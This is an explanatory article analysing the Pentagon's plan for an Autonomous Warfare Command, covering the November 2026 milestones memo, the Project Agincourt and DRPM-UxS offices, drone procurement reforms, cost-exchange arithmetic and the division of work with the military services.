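# The Pentagon's deadlines for creating an Autonomous Warfare Command

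## What the memo orders and what the command is meant to be

The Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, is a planned headquarters of the United States military for drones and other robotic weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 and wants it in place by 1 October 2027 under a four-star officer, the highest rank of general or admiral in normal use. A start-up team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West and Max Strasiser, has a year to prepare it, and on 30 November the two men issued a one-page memo setting dates for the first steps. Vincent (2026) disclosed the memo on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, published on the defence news site DefenseScoop.

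The early deadlines are tight, with four days for issuing the first instructions to the force and 38 for choosing a commander. How much work they require depends on who has to act, which depends on what kind of organisation the Pentagon is trying to build.

### Commands, services and unmanned weapons

The US military separates producing forces from using them. The military services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit people, train them and buy their equipment. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services in operations. For instance, the Navy pays for a destroyer and trains its crew, but when the ship sails to the Gulf, the combatant commander for the Middle East decides what it does there. That commander answers to the defense secretary and the president, not to the head of the Navy.

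There are 11 combatant commands, each responsible for either a part of the world or a specific task, according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Southern Command is regional and covers Central and South America and the Caribbean. Cyber Command and Special Operations Command are functional, which means each is responsible for a kind of warfare rather than a territory. The Pentagon rarely adds a command, and the most recent was Space Command in 2019.

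An ordinary combatant command depends on the military services for nearly everything it uses. If its commander wants a cheaper drone, a service usually has to write the requirement, find the money and sign the contract. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers a service normally holds, such as buying equipment, controlling a budget and shaping training and careers. Special Operations Command is a partial precedent, because it directs forces and also buys some of the equipment specific to them. Nobody has published a list of the powers sought for the new command.

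Announcements tend to use "drone", "unmanned", "robotic" and "autonomous" interchangeably, but the differences matter here. An unmanned system is any aircraft, boat or vehicle with nobody aboard. It may be remotely operated, with a person at a distance steering it and deciding when to fire. Pilots fly many of the small attack drones used in Ukraine this way, over a video link. An autonomous weapon, as Pentagon policy has used the term since 2012, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. Many systems fall between the two. A drone may navigate to an area by itself, or hold its course when jamming cuts the radio link, and still leave the choice of target to a person.

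Despite its name, the command would deal with all of these. Its mission statement uses the broadest of the terms, "unmanned capabilities", which covers both a remotely flown quadcopter that cannot choose a target and a weapon that picks its own.

### The announcement at Quantico

Hegseth presented the plan in his "State of the Force" address to hundreds of junior officers and enlisted troops at Marine Corps Base Quantico, Virginia. Among other announcements, he increased a planned cut from 10% to 20% of the roughly 800 general and admiral posts, due by 1 January 2027, so the Pentagon is creating a four-star job while it abolishes others.

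The accounts agree on the command's rank. Hegseth said it would be equivalent to the existing geographic and functional combatant commands, according to *‘No beardos, No weirdos, No wimps’* (The New York Times, 2026). *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a summary of the Pentagon's own release, describes a four-star functional combatant command by 1 October 2027, and *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Two weeks later, Hegseth added that each service would set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). A component command is the part of a service that works for a particular combatant command, and the existing combatant commands have them too.

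The command Hegseth announced in September ranks higher than the one he had promised earlier, and it has no parent headquarters. In April 2026 he told the House Armed Services Committee that he would shortly announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, DefenseScoop reported at the time. A sub-unified command sits under an existing combatant command, as Joint Special Operations Command sits under Special Operations Command, so the new command would have had a parent headquarters to rely on.

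A third body, the SOUTHCOM Autonomous Warfare Command, has nearly the same name. Southern Command launched it about a week before that April hearing, and it uses unmanned systems against cartel networks and in disaster relief, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub unified command*. The November deadlines do not apply to this regional organisation, which already exists.

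Hegseth's main argument was that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He said that cheap computing, advanced AI and commercial manufacturing now let forces carry out precise strikes they could not previously afford, while the Pentagon still buys weapons through a process built for large, slow programmes. He proposed to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that the people who use a drone and the people who build it can quickly change it together.

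Hegseth's chief example was Ukraine, which was short of conventional armour and aircraft and turned to inexpensive unmanned systems for reconnaissance and attack. Reuters cites an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties. Hegseth concluded that the United States needed "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), rather than a copy of a particular Ukrainian drone.

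He also had an example from the United States' own war with Iran, which had by then lasted seven months. Cheap Iranian drones had killed American troops, and US forces had fired hundreds of expensive interceptors at Iranian missiles and drones, according to Associated Press' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026), which also cites experts who expect contractors to need at least three years to refill the stocks of key weapons. Military planners use the term "cost exchange" for the comparison between what one side spends to attack or destroy a target and what the other side spends or loses. In an invented example, a defender who shoots down a $50,000 drone with a $1 million missile protects the base but spends twenty times as much as the attacker.

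Taking the crew out of an aircraft does not fix this by itself. The Reaper drone is unmanned but expensive, and the United States lost an estimated $1 billion worth of them in the campaign against Iran, according to TechSpot's *Pentagon unveils AutoWarCom, a new four-star command* (2026). Hegseth wants large numbers of machines that are cheap enough to lose, or, in his phrase, "both quality and quantity".

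The evidence from both wars strongly supports the value of cheap drones, but it is much weaker on whether a new four-star headquarters is the way to get them. In Hegseth's own description of Ukraine's experience, feedback passes quickly between frontline units and engineers who can change the product. Project Agincourt is supposed to shift decisions and money toward frontline units for that reason. Yet it is ultimately meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, which would centralise them. The two aims can coexist if the headquarters mostly supplies money, common standards and quick contracts, but requiring units to get its permission would add another layer of approval.

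The rest of the department has not moved consistently in the direction of the speech either. The Associated Press reported that a US Army unit in Europe that specialised in drone warfare had recently been ordered to stop and return to being a traditional infantry battalion, and that a bipartisan group of lawmakers had asked the Army to explain. A single battalion's orders are weak evidence of wider policy. But a service can make this kind of decision by itself under the present division of labour, and a combatant command without service-like authorities would have few ways to prevent another.

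Hegseth set up Project Agincourt on 30 September. For the command itself, he gave a target date and said that the department would work with Congress on the necessary legislation. Several outlets covering the speech wrote that the Pentagon "creates" or "launched" the command, but the Associated Press accurately reported that Hegseth had announced "the intention to create" it.

### The memo of 30 November

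The memo came exactly two months after the speech. West, Project Agincourt's chief executive officer, and Strasiser, its chief operating officer, addressed it to senior Pentagon leaders, the combatant commanders and the directors of the defence agencies. Vincent reports that they directed the project to deliver a "Plan of Action and Milestones". They gave most of the work to their own team and told the rest of the department what to expect from it.

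They also wrote that the command's mission now had official approval. Under the approved statement, the command is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by bringing together the joint force (the combined forces of all the services) and industry "to rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". It is also meant to "operationalize adaptation and deliver persistent combat power", and to do all this "while winning the cost exchange".

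Most of that, including building and sustaining equipment and dealing with industry, is work that combatant commands ordinarily leave to a service or a buying office. Only "deliver persistent combat power" sounds like the job of a headquarters that directs forces, and even that could mean supplying drones for other commanders to fight with. The reported statement does not name a region, any forces that would belong to the command or any operation it would run. It also does not mention defence against enemy drones, although Hegseth had included that in his remarks to Congress in April. The Pentagon already has a separate task force for that defence, Joint Interagency Task Force 401.

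The statement leaves open whether the command will mainly equip other commands, mainly fight, or do both. Its role affects every later deadline. A headquarters that buys drones for other commands first needs money and contracting powers, while one that uses drones in combat needs assigned units, trained operators and rules for the use of force.

"Winning the cost exchange" is the only part of the mission that an observer could later check with numbers, at least in principle, but someone would first have to decide what to count. A cheap drone costs more to use than its purchase price if it needs a team of trained operators, a satellite link and a ship to launch it, and a target's value to the enemy may have little to do with what the enemy paid for it. No method of counting has become public.

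The table gives the milestones as Vincent reports them. The days are calendar days counted from 30 November.

| Deadline | Days allowed | Reported step | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | 4 | Send implementation guidance to the joint force | Project Agincourt |
| 4 December 2026 | 4 | Direct the services on career fields and ratings for robotics | Project Agincourt, then the services |
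| 31 December 2026 | 31 | Confer with Congress on proposed acquisition and service-like authorities | Project Agincourt and Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | 38 | Send the choice of first permanent commander to the president | Hegseth and his staff |
| 1 October 2027 | 305 | Reach initial operational capability | The whole department, with Congress and the Senate |

The first two steps were due in the same working week, on Monday, November 30 and Friday, December 4. That is feasible only if the documents were nearly finished when the memo went out. The Pentagon can complete both steps alone by sending documents. "Ratings" is the Navy's word for enlisted job specialties. Hegseth had told his audience at Quantico that the department was phasing in new job categories for autonomy that same day, but two months later the direction to the services was still on a to-do list.

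The steps after that depend on more people. Members of Congress or their staff must take part in talks, and Hegseth must choose a commander. Meeting the October 2027 date depends on all the earlier steps, plus several that have no reported date, such as finding a headquarters and staffing it.

Initial operational capability (IOC) is the point at which a new organisation is declared able to do a first, limited part of its mission. The Pentagon decides what that part is for each organisation. In September the department gave 1 October 2027 as the target for establishing the command, but the memo sets that date for "reaching Initial Operational Capability". Interpreted strictly, this is a harder goal, because the command would have to be established some time earlier. It might be an easier one if a small staff with one limited task is enough to qualify. Without published criteria, we can't tell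 which West and Strasiser intend.

In October the two men had published an open letter to the joint force and industry. According to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), which summarizes the letter, they wanted to measure success by how fast an operational problem gets a fielded solution, not by paperwork milestones. Yet every reported step before October 2027 is a document, a conversation or a name. A headquarters has to start with paperwork, but the project could meet all of its winter deadlines without getting one more drone to a unit.

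### What the dates commit the Pentagon to

Brief accounts of the memo can mislead in three places.

The memo was written in November and became known in December. The first deadline came two days after DefenseScoop's story of 2 December, but the recipients had four days to meet it, so the schedule was less frantic than it looks from the story's date. The whole project has 366 days from the speech, and 61 of them had passed when the memo came out.

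The Pentagon has until 7 January to send President Donald Trump the name of a proposed commander. Vincent's article says so in its opening but later uses the shorter phrase "nominating the commander", which readers could take to mean the formal nomination. By law, the president nominates an officer for a four-star post and the Senate then votes on the appointment. Hegseth can therefore meet the deadline with a letter to the White House, even if no nomination has reached the Senate. The word "permanent" in the same passage leaves room for an interim commander.

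The December deadline is only for conferring with Congress. A briefing to the relevant committees before New Year's Eve would meet it, regardless of how they responded. Obtaining a law is a separate step that would take much longer, and the reported milestones include no date for it. West and Strasiser evidently considered that a law might not come, since the memo adds that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

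The memo's full text is not public, and DefenseScoop's article is the only source for it, which limits how firmly anyone can hold the Pentagon to these dates. The article quotes the memo directly on the initial operational capability (IOC) date, the mission and the fallback of delegation. The interim deadlines appear in Vincent's paraphrase, so the exact verbs, which matter a good deal, are hers. She also writes that the key milestones "include" the ones she lists, so there may be others.

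The public also does not know who approved the command's mission statement, which authorities the Pentagon has proposed to Congress, or what the command must be able to do on 1 October 2027. The day after the Quantico speech, TechSpot, citing Air & Space Forces Magazine, described the command's leadership and precise structure as unclear. The memo, as reported, adds a date for the leadership but no details about the structure.

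DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon for comment before publication and said it would update its story with any reply. As of 3 December, the story included no reply. The first deadline passed the next day. It is among the hardest for outsiders to check because guidance to the joint force can go out through internal channels without public notice.

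## The office that runs the start-up year and how it plans to buy drones

Project Agincourt, the team that had to send out the 4 December guidance, exists for only a year. Its chief executive also runs the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems (DRPM-UxS), a buying office that is three months older and has firmer powers. Hegseth created that office on 29 June 2026 to put most of the military's drone programmes under one manager, and on 30 September he also gave it the job of preparing the command.

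A Pentagon portfolio manager runs a group of related weapons programmes, and a "direct reporting" one answers to the top of the department instead of to a service. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) founded the office with *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). In it, Hegseth told the office, DRPM-UxS, to direct all work to develop, buy, field and maintain unmanned systems, with some exceptions. The office may borrow people and organisations from elsewhere in the department, but this power "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces", so it can tell the Navy how to buy a robot boat but can't send one to sea. This limit explains why Hegseth can't simply rename the buying office and call it a command.

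It is unclear whether the office will move into the command in October 2027 or stay outside as its supplier. If it stays outside, the commander will have to ask another organisation for equipment, as most combatant commanders do now. Fulfilling Hegseth's promise to combine procurement with operations would then depend on how well the two organisations work together.

### Who does what

Owen West is chief executive of both DRPM-UxS and Project Agincourt. A Marine Corps veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, he was running the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, when Hegseth picked him, and he is now on leave from it. Hegseth gave him three jobs, according to *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026): overseeing the buying office's existing work, testing a new way to buy drones, and setting up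 the command.

Max Strasiser, the project's chief operating officer, is a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer, the second-highest enlisted grade. He previously led the development of unmanned boats, aircraft and containerised systems at Naval Special Warfare Development Group, better known as SEAL Team Six. At Quantico, Hegseth assigned West "strategic risk, resources, and scale" and Strasiser "operational problem-solving and the realities of employment in combat". Enlisted sailors do not normally co-sign directives to four-star commanders. The choice fits the plan's premise that people who have used the equipment should help decide what the Pentagon buys.

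Travis Metz, West's former deputy, is acting director of DIU and reports directly to Hegseth, not to West. But the June memo makes DIU the main point of contact between companies and the programmes in West's portfolio, so West depends on DIU to reach the manufacturers. The two have worked together for some time, including on the Department of Government Efficiency's cost-cutting inside the Pentagon, which probably helps. A successor to either might find the arrangement harder.

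Bonnie Evangelista leads procurement at DRPM-UxS, according to people who spoke to Vincent for *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team* (2026). She is a career contracting official who helped found Tradewinds, an online marketplace where the Pentagon buys commercial AI and data products. Her LinkedIn profile lists "challenging legacy buying models" among her duties. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about her role or how many of the team's positions it had filled.

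The office's chain of command is not entirely clear. In June Hegseth had the head of DRPM-UxS report to the deputy secretary, Stephen Feinberg. In October an unnamed official told DefenseScoop that West would report to Hegseth, which would give West more weight in disputes with the services. But under the June memo Feinberg also chairs the office's executive board, receives its monthly progress updates and settles disputes over drone budgets. If those provisions still apply, a service secretary who dislikes one of West's budget decisions can appeal to Feinberg, and West can bypass Feinberg and go to Hegseth.

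The June memo also set deadlines of its own, counted from the manager's appointment:

- Within 60 days, the manager must propose an organisation with clear lines of responsibility and list any further powers it needs.
- Within 90 days, the manager must identify every existing programme that will come under the office, with its cost, schedule and staff, and submit a plan for using the office's powers.
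- Within 120 days, the manager must set out the conditions a drone has to meet before mass production.

If the deadlines run from West's appointment on 30 September, the organisation plan was due on 29 November, the day before the milestones memo went out. The list of programmes is due on 29 December and the production conditions on 28 January 2027. The list deserves the most attention because it is due two days before the deadline for conferring with Congress. Without it, Project Agincourt would be asking for new powers before establishing what it already controls.

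### The drone programmes it inherited

The oldest effort in the merger is Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced in August 2023. Its main goal was to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon kept many details secret, but according to press reports, Replicator had delivered only hundreds by the end of that period. It did show that the department's top leaders could push a purchase through faster than the usual process.

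The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in 2025 and took on autonomous systems for air, land and sea. The June memo put the group's director under DRPM-UxS but left its staff where they were. By October the group had become Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare and reported directly to DRPM-UxS, according to an Army colonel quoted in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (Vincent, 2026). The work has had three names in about three years. Each reorganisation may have been sensible, but each makes it harder to hold anyone to the original target. No public count of the systems the group delivered has accompanied its change to a task force.

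The Drone Dominance Program, which Metz ran, has a budget of about $1 billion. It grew out of a July 2025 memo in which Hegseth called for massive numbers of cheap drones. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* places these at the "low" end of a mix of many disposable drones and fewer expensive ones. The department then asked industry for more than 300,000 drones, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

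The department planned to buy drones in four rounds. In the first, 12 companies were to make 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each. In the last, five companies were to make 150,000 at about $2,300 each. These figures are orders and targets, so they don't show how many working drones have reached units that know how to fly them. The programme continues, and the June memo gives DRPM-UxS authority over the small aircraft the programme buys.

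DIU, which remains a separate organisation, contributes contacts and contracting experience more than hardware. Its remit used to be much wider than weapons, but as director West cut its seven technology portfolios to three: drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs", the networks that link sensors to weapons. This committed most of DIU to the same purpose as his new office.

The June realignment was meant to put all this, and the services' own programmes, under one person. It came three weeks after a Senate proposal for a robotics combatant command, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*. DRPM-UxS took charge of ground robots, most robot boats, swarming software, counter-drone systems and the smaller unmanned aircraft. The Pentagon sorts unmanned aircraft into five groups by weight, operating altitude and speed, and the office gets groups 1 to 3, which range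 from hand-launched quadcopters to aircraft of about 600 kilograms.

The office's control has large exceptions. Programmes that already count as major acquisitions stay where they are, as does the Navy's medium-sized robot boat, and the office must share underwater drones with the manager for submarines. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026) points out that the office also does not get the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the jet-powered drones meant to fly alongside fighters. The Reaper, a heavier drone, also falls outside groups 1 to 3. The "single joint integrator" therefore controls nearly all the cheap drones and few of the expensive ones, though it may set data and communications standards with the programmes it does not own. This division is reasonable if the purpose is to field drones in large numbers. However, much of the money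 for unmanned systems, including some of the $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems that MeriTalk found in the budget proposal, might go to aircraft and ships outside West's control.

Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the counter-drone body, also came under the office's direction and gained responsibility for stopping unmanned boats and vehicles as well as aircraft. Its staff stayed in place too. Hegseth has kept issuing separate orders about this work. In November he released a corrected version of recent guidance on faster approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

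The Pentagon had used this kind of manager three times before. General Michael Guetlein has run the Golden Dome missile defence project since July 2025, Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher oversees submarines, and General Dale White oversees a group of Air Force programmes including the B-21 bomber. Breaking Defense suggests that the drone job most resembles Golden Dome, where the manager must connect systems that already have programme managers in several services. West has many small programmes whose managers have their own bosses, while White can concentrate on a few large ones.

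### From a unit's problem to a drone in the field

A military service ordinarily begins by writing a requirement, a formal description of what new equipment must do, and senior officials review it. The service then needs funding. The department drafts each budget more than a year before it can spend the money, so a need that arises in spring may have to wait for the budget after next. A contracting office then invites bids, testers try out the product, and officials decide whether to produce it.

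Auditors found that the expected wait for even an initial capability from the largest programmes had grown by 18 months to almost 12 years, according to a letter from Warren, Blumenthal and colleagues. That figure covers programmes such as warships and fighter jets, so comparing it with the time needed for a quadcopter would be unfair. But in Ukraine a drone can need a new radio or new software within weeks because the other side has learned to jam it, and even a well-run budget cycle is too slow for that.

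Hegseth was already changing how the Pentagon buys weapons in general. In a memo that Hastings (2026) summarised for industry in *Discussion on Hegseth memo*, he ordered the department to treat speed as its "organizing principle". According to The Cipher Brief, the reform scraps the old system for approving requirements and accepts an "85% solution" at first if it arrives sooner. The approach he calls "warfighting acquisition" goes further by moving some decisions out of the Pentagon.

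He wrote in the 30 September memo that DRPM-UxS would "push decisions and dollars to the edge of our operational forces". Hegseth and West have described the model mostly in outline. The steps below combine their description with the powers in the June memo. They use the example of a hypothetical infantry unit whose drones lose their video link two kilometres out.

The unit reports a problem, such as a drone's video cutting out when the enemy jams a certain frequency, without having to specify a replacement radio. This leaves engineers free to suggest something else, such as a fibre-optic cable or software that flies the last stretch unaided. Someone still has to choose among hundreds of such reports, because a problem that troubles one battalion may not justify a factory order. Strasiser's half of the leadership seems the natural place to make that judgement.

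**Engineers and manufacturers work beside the unit.** Under the ordinary system, they might see a unit's complaint only after it had passed through several offices. Task Force Easy, commanded by Colonel Michael Penn, is a small Pentagon example of the closer arrangement. It began under the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and concentrates on small aircraft and ground robots, starting with one-way attack drones that a pilot steers by video. Penn is also setting up a team to work on training, tactics and standards and to help the Army's combat training centres evaluate the equipment. "It's not just about buying 1,000 drones," he told an Army conference in October. He wants an organisation that learns and updates its equipment faster, and he said US forces currently adapt more slowly than their enemies. The task force is new, and he gave no figures for how quickly it had solved problems.

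**Officials release money near the front.** Hegseth gave unit commanders more authority over small drones in 2025, but they can spend only the money that others have made available to them. West can also order the services' contracting offices to prioritise drone purchases and use faster types of agreement. These include the "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most of the usual purchasing rules, and the "commercial solutions opening", in which the Pentagon describes a problem and companies propose answers. He can move funds between drone programmes within limits, because Congress approves money for stated purposes and larger shifts need a formal request through the department's comptroller. This step depends more than any other on people outside the project.

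**The unit tests the result, and DRPM-UxS scales it up or drops it.** The June memo lets the office decide when a system is ready for mass production and stop one that isn't ready from being fielded. In the example, the unit flies 20 modified drones against real or simulated jamming. If most get through, West's office can order thousands and offer the fix to other units with the same problem. If they don't, the unit and the engineers try again, having lost a few weeks and a modest sum. Dropping systems is likely to be the hard part, because a weapon with a budget line, a supplier and a supportive member of Congress tends to survive poor results.

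In their October letter, West and Strasiser measure success by how quickly an operational problem gets a fielded solution. According to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command*, the solution must also be "scalable", and they added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". Speed is a better measure than the number of drones bought, since purchased drones can sit in a warehouse, but it still needs a definition of when the clock starts and stops. A team could stop it when the first five drones arrive, or when every unit with the problem has them, which might be a year later. Measuring speed alone also rewards choosing easy problems. Counting how many solutions are still in use six months later would partly correct for this, and the Pentagon could publish both numbers without revealing much about the equipment.

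### Working out the cost exchange

Hegseth's September memo requires the new system to end up "on the right side of the cost exchange". For air defence the basic calculation is:

cost ratio = (price of one interceptor × interceptors fired per kill) ÷ price of the attacking drone

A ratio above 1 means that the defender spends more than the attacker. In a realistic case, the attacking drone costs $40,000, within the $20,000 to $50,000 that analysts usually give for Iran's Shahed-136, and the missile costs $4 million, roughly what the US Army pays for its newest Patriot interceptor. Both figures are rounded public estimates, and the two cheaper interceptors in the table are hypothetical.

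| Interceptor | Price per shot | Ratio at 1 shot per kill | Ratio at 2 shots | Ratio at 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4,000,000 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Mid-priced missile | $100,000 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Interceptor drone | $15,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The number of shots per kill depends on the missile's accuracy and on how the crew fires. A crew that fires one missile at a time, each with a 50% chance of hitting, will use two per kill on average. A crew that fires in pairs because it may not get a second try will use at least two, even when the first would have been enough. This hardly matters for the Patriot, since the defender spends far more than the attacker either way. But it matters for the $15,000 interceptor, which costs less than the drone at two shots per kill and more at three.

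The ratio also leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. If a drone has an even chance of destroying a $100 million aircraft on the ground, letting it through costs $50 million on average. Two Patriots cost $8 million, so the crew should fire despite a ratio of 200. If the target is an empty $2 million warehouse, the expected loss at the same odds is only $1 million, less than the cost of the missiles. The two costs are equal when the target is worth $16 million. This calculation excludes human lives, and a commander will rightly use a Patriot to protect a barracks.

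A defender can therefore be right to fire every time and still lose the campaign. A hundred such drones cost the attacker $4 million, while stopping them with pairs of Patriots takes 200 missiles, which cost $800 million and take years to replace. The remedy is a cheaper interceptor, and the drone office and other parts of the Pentagon are looking for one. According to Axios' *Future of Defense*, the Pentagon plans a low-cost missile called CAMP and might buy up to 3,500 a year.

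When American forces are attacking, the most important figure is the cost of each target destroyed. West had already set out to reduce the military's "cost per kill" while he ran DIU. At Drone Dominance's opening price of $5,000, a unit that needs ten drones for each hit spends $50,000 per hit. The planned fall to $2,300 would reduce this to $23,000. But a unit could save as much at the old price by raising its hit rate from 10% to about 22%, perhaps with a better radio or better-trained pilots. Buying on unit price alone could therefore lead the Pentagon to reject a drone that costs twice as much but gets through jamming three times as often, even though it would cost less per target destroyed.

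### How fast buying can go wrong

The most obvious danger is equipment that does not work. Field trials catch some faults well, because a unit notices at once if its drone can't find the target, but they are much worse at catching rare ones. If a type of battery catches fire once in 2,000 charges, the fault will probably not show up in a trial with 20 drones, but it will cause regular fires in a force of 100,000.

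To guard against this, Hegseth gave DRPM-UxS the power to set safety certification standards, oversee operational tests and halt fielding. But West, who holds these powers, is also responsible for moving fast and has publicly promised to be judged on speed. The executive board could act as a check, since it includes the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the service secretaries, but its chair, the deputy secretary, also wants drones quickly. In a letter to the Pentagon, US senator Gallego (2026) asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm during development, testing and fielding. The same question now applies to its successor. If the office sees dozens of new designs in a year and halts none, the most likely explanation is that nobody is checking very carefully. Units leaving their issued drones in storage and buying their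 own would be another bad sign.

Weak competition is a problem that takes longer to appear. When a company's engineers spend weeks with a unit, they come to understand its problem better than any rival can, and the unit will naturally want to buy from them. This is partly the purpose, but it gives the first company to work with the unit a large advantage in winning the follow-on order, which is where the money is. Drone Dominance's plan to cut its suppliers from 12 to five has a similar trade-off, since larger orders lower the price now but leave fewer firms to bid later.

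The June memo puts all the department's online drone marketplaces under DRPM-UxS and forbids new ones without its approval. A single marketplace makes it easier for units to compare products, but leaves a company that can't get listed with few other ways to sell to the department. West could reduce this problem by publishing each problem after the first trial and letting other firms attempt it. Outsiders could judge how strong the competition is by how often the firm that ran a trial also wins the large contract, and by whether prices keep falling after the number of suppliers drops.

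Conflicts of interest are likely wherever officials, investors and manufacturers work this closely. Metz spent 25 years in venture capital and private equity and now heads the office that deals with drone companies. That background is useful for judging start-ups, and nothing in the reporting suggests he has misused his position. Federal law bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, so whether he and his colleagues comply depends on what they still own and which decisions they stay out of.

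The closest thing to an open conflict of interest is in Project Meridian, a project related to Agincourt that Hegseth also announced at Quantico. Meridian is to identify the technologies the military will need in future wars. Vincent reported that its co-directors include Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the drone maker Anduril, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. Meridian doesn't buy anything, but its advice could shape what DRPM-UxS buys later, and Luckey's and Musk's companies could be among the sellers. The June memo allows only government employees and military personnel on the DRPM-UxS executive board. It also puts the office's lawyers under the supervision of the department's general counsel, so West cannot simply pick a lawyer who agrees with him. These rules are only a partial safeguard because they don't cover advisers on a related project such as Meridian.

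Finally, drones that units develop separately may not work together. If one battalion's drone uses its own radio and control software, another battalion can't fly it without new equipment and training, and a commander can't see both units' drones on one screen. A force with many different local designs could also be very hard to supply. DRPM-UxS is supposed to prevent these problems with open technical standards, which let parts and software from different companies fit together. It has authority to enforce them on every unmanned system in the department, including those whose programmes it does not run.

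A unit with a jamming problem wants the new radio this week, but checking it against a common standard takes time. Waiving the standard whenever someone is in a hurry would soon make it meaningless, while never waiving it would turn West's office into the kind of approval layer that Hegseth set out to remove. A workable compromise is to let units try anything in small numbers but require it to meet the standard before a large order. That rule would fit naturally in the conditions for mass production, which are due in late January if the deadline is counted from West's appointment.

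## Dividing the work with the military services and creating robotics careers

Project Agincourt had to issue two documents by Friday, 4 December, one giving the joint force implementation guidance and the other directing the services on career fields and ratings for robotics. As of 5 December, the Pentagon had announced neither, and no news reports of their release had appeared. This is weak evidence of a missed deadline, because such guidance usually stays internal. The November memo became public only because Vincent obtained a copy.

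The direction to create robotics careers should be easier to spot once the services act on it. The Navy and Marine Corps post many personnel changes as administrative messages on public websites. If nothing about robotics careers has appeared there by late spring, either the direction never went out or the services are slow to follow it.

The content of the documents matters more than their date. Useful guidance would specify the units and posts involved, the dates and a source of money, but a request that the services "support" the command would also meet the deadline. It also matters who signs the documents. In June Hegseth ordered the service secretaries to carry out buying and funding decisions on unmanned systems as DRPM-UxS directs, within the law and the rules for moving money, according to the Department of War memo. But each service manages its own careers, so a direction about them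 would carry more weight from Hegseth than from West.

### What the guidance has to settle

The services first need to know which units and programmes will move. If the clock started with West's appointment, his full list of drone programmes is due on 29 December, 25 days after the deadline for the guidance that should be based on it. Even the ownership of the best-known unit, the task force that used to be the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, is uncertain. According to an Army colonel, it reports to DRPM-UxS, but *Breaking Defense Reports on AUSA 2026, Autonomy Push and Army Modernization Challenges* (2026), a summary of that outlet's coverage, places it inside Special Operations Command. Both can be true if one organisation houses the staff and the other directs the work. In that case, the new commander would have to negotiate with both to get the task force.

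Training and maintenance needs vary widely by machine. A unit can throw away a broken $2,000 quadcopter, but a robot boat needs mechanics, spare parts and one of the Navy's docks. The services also own nearly all the schools and training ranges. It would make sense for them to keep maintaining anything large enough to repair, while the command sets a common standard for operators' skills.

The hardest question is who commands the drones in a regional war. If China attacked Taiwan, the four-star officer at Indo-Pacific Command would run the American side of the war, but the new commander, who has the same rank, would have a stock of attack drones and the people who fly them. The existing functional commands have handled this in different ways. Special Operations Command trains and equips its forces, but a team working in a region normally takes orders from the regional commander. Cyber Command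 keeps control of most of its teams and runs operations in support of the regional commanders, partly because computer networks cross regional boundaries.

An attack drone with a range of 20 kilometres is much more like a special forces team than a cyber operation. It shares the sky with friendly helicopters and artillery shells, and somebody nearby has to keep them apart. The regional commander therefore seems the better default, perhaps with an exception for long-range drones that cross between regions.

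General Francis Donovan, the commander of Southern Command, ordered the creation of its regional drone organisation in April, according to U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The guidance must specify whether Donovan keeps it once the larger command exists, and whether other regional commanders may build their own.

Finally, the guidance has to define the job of the component commands, which Hegseth wants every service to set up. The head of a component command answers to both the service, which handles pay, discipline and most training, and the combatant commander, who directs operations. Disputes arise where those responsibilities overlap. For example, the command might want a Marine drone unit for a six-month trial while the Marine Corps wants it on a ship, so the guidance has to establish in advance whose order prevails.

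### How the services have organised themselves

Hegseth made the promise about component commands that Myers and Tucker reported at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army on 14 October. West moderated the panel, "Project Agincourt: Autonomous Warfare". Besides Hegseth, the line-up included Air Force Secretary Troy Meink, acting Army Secretary Adam Telle and acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao, according to Defense News' *Pete Hegseth to discuss autonomous warfare at AUSA Annual 2026* (2026).

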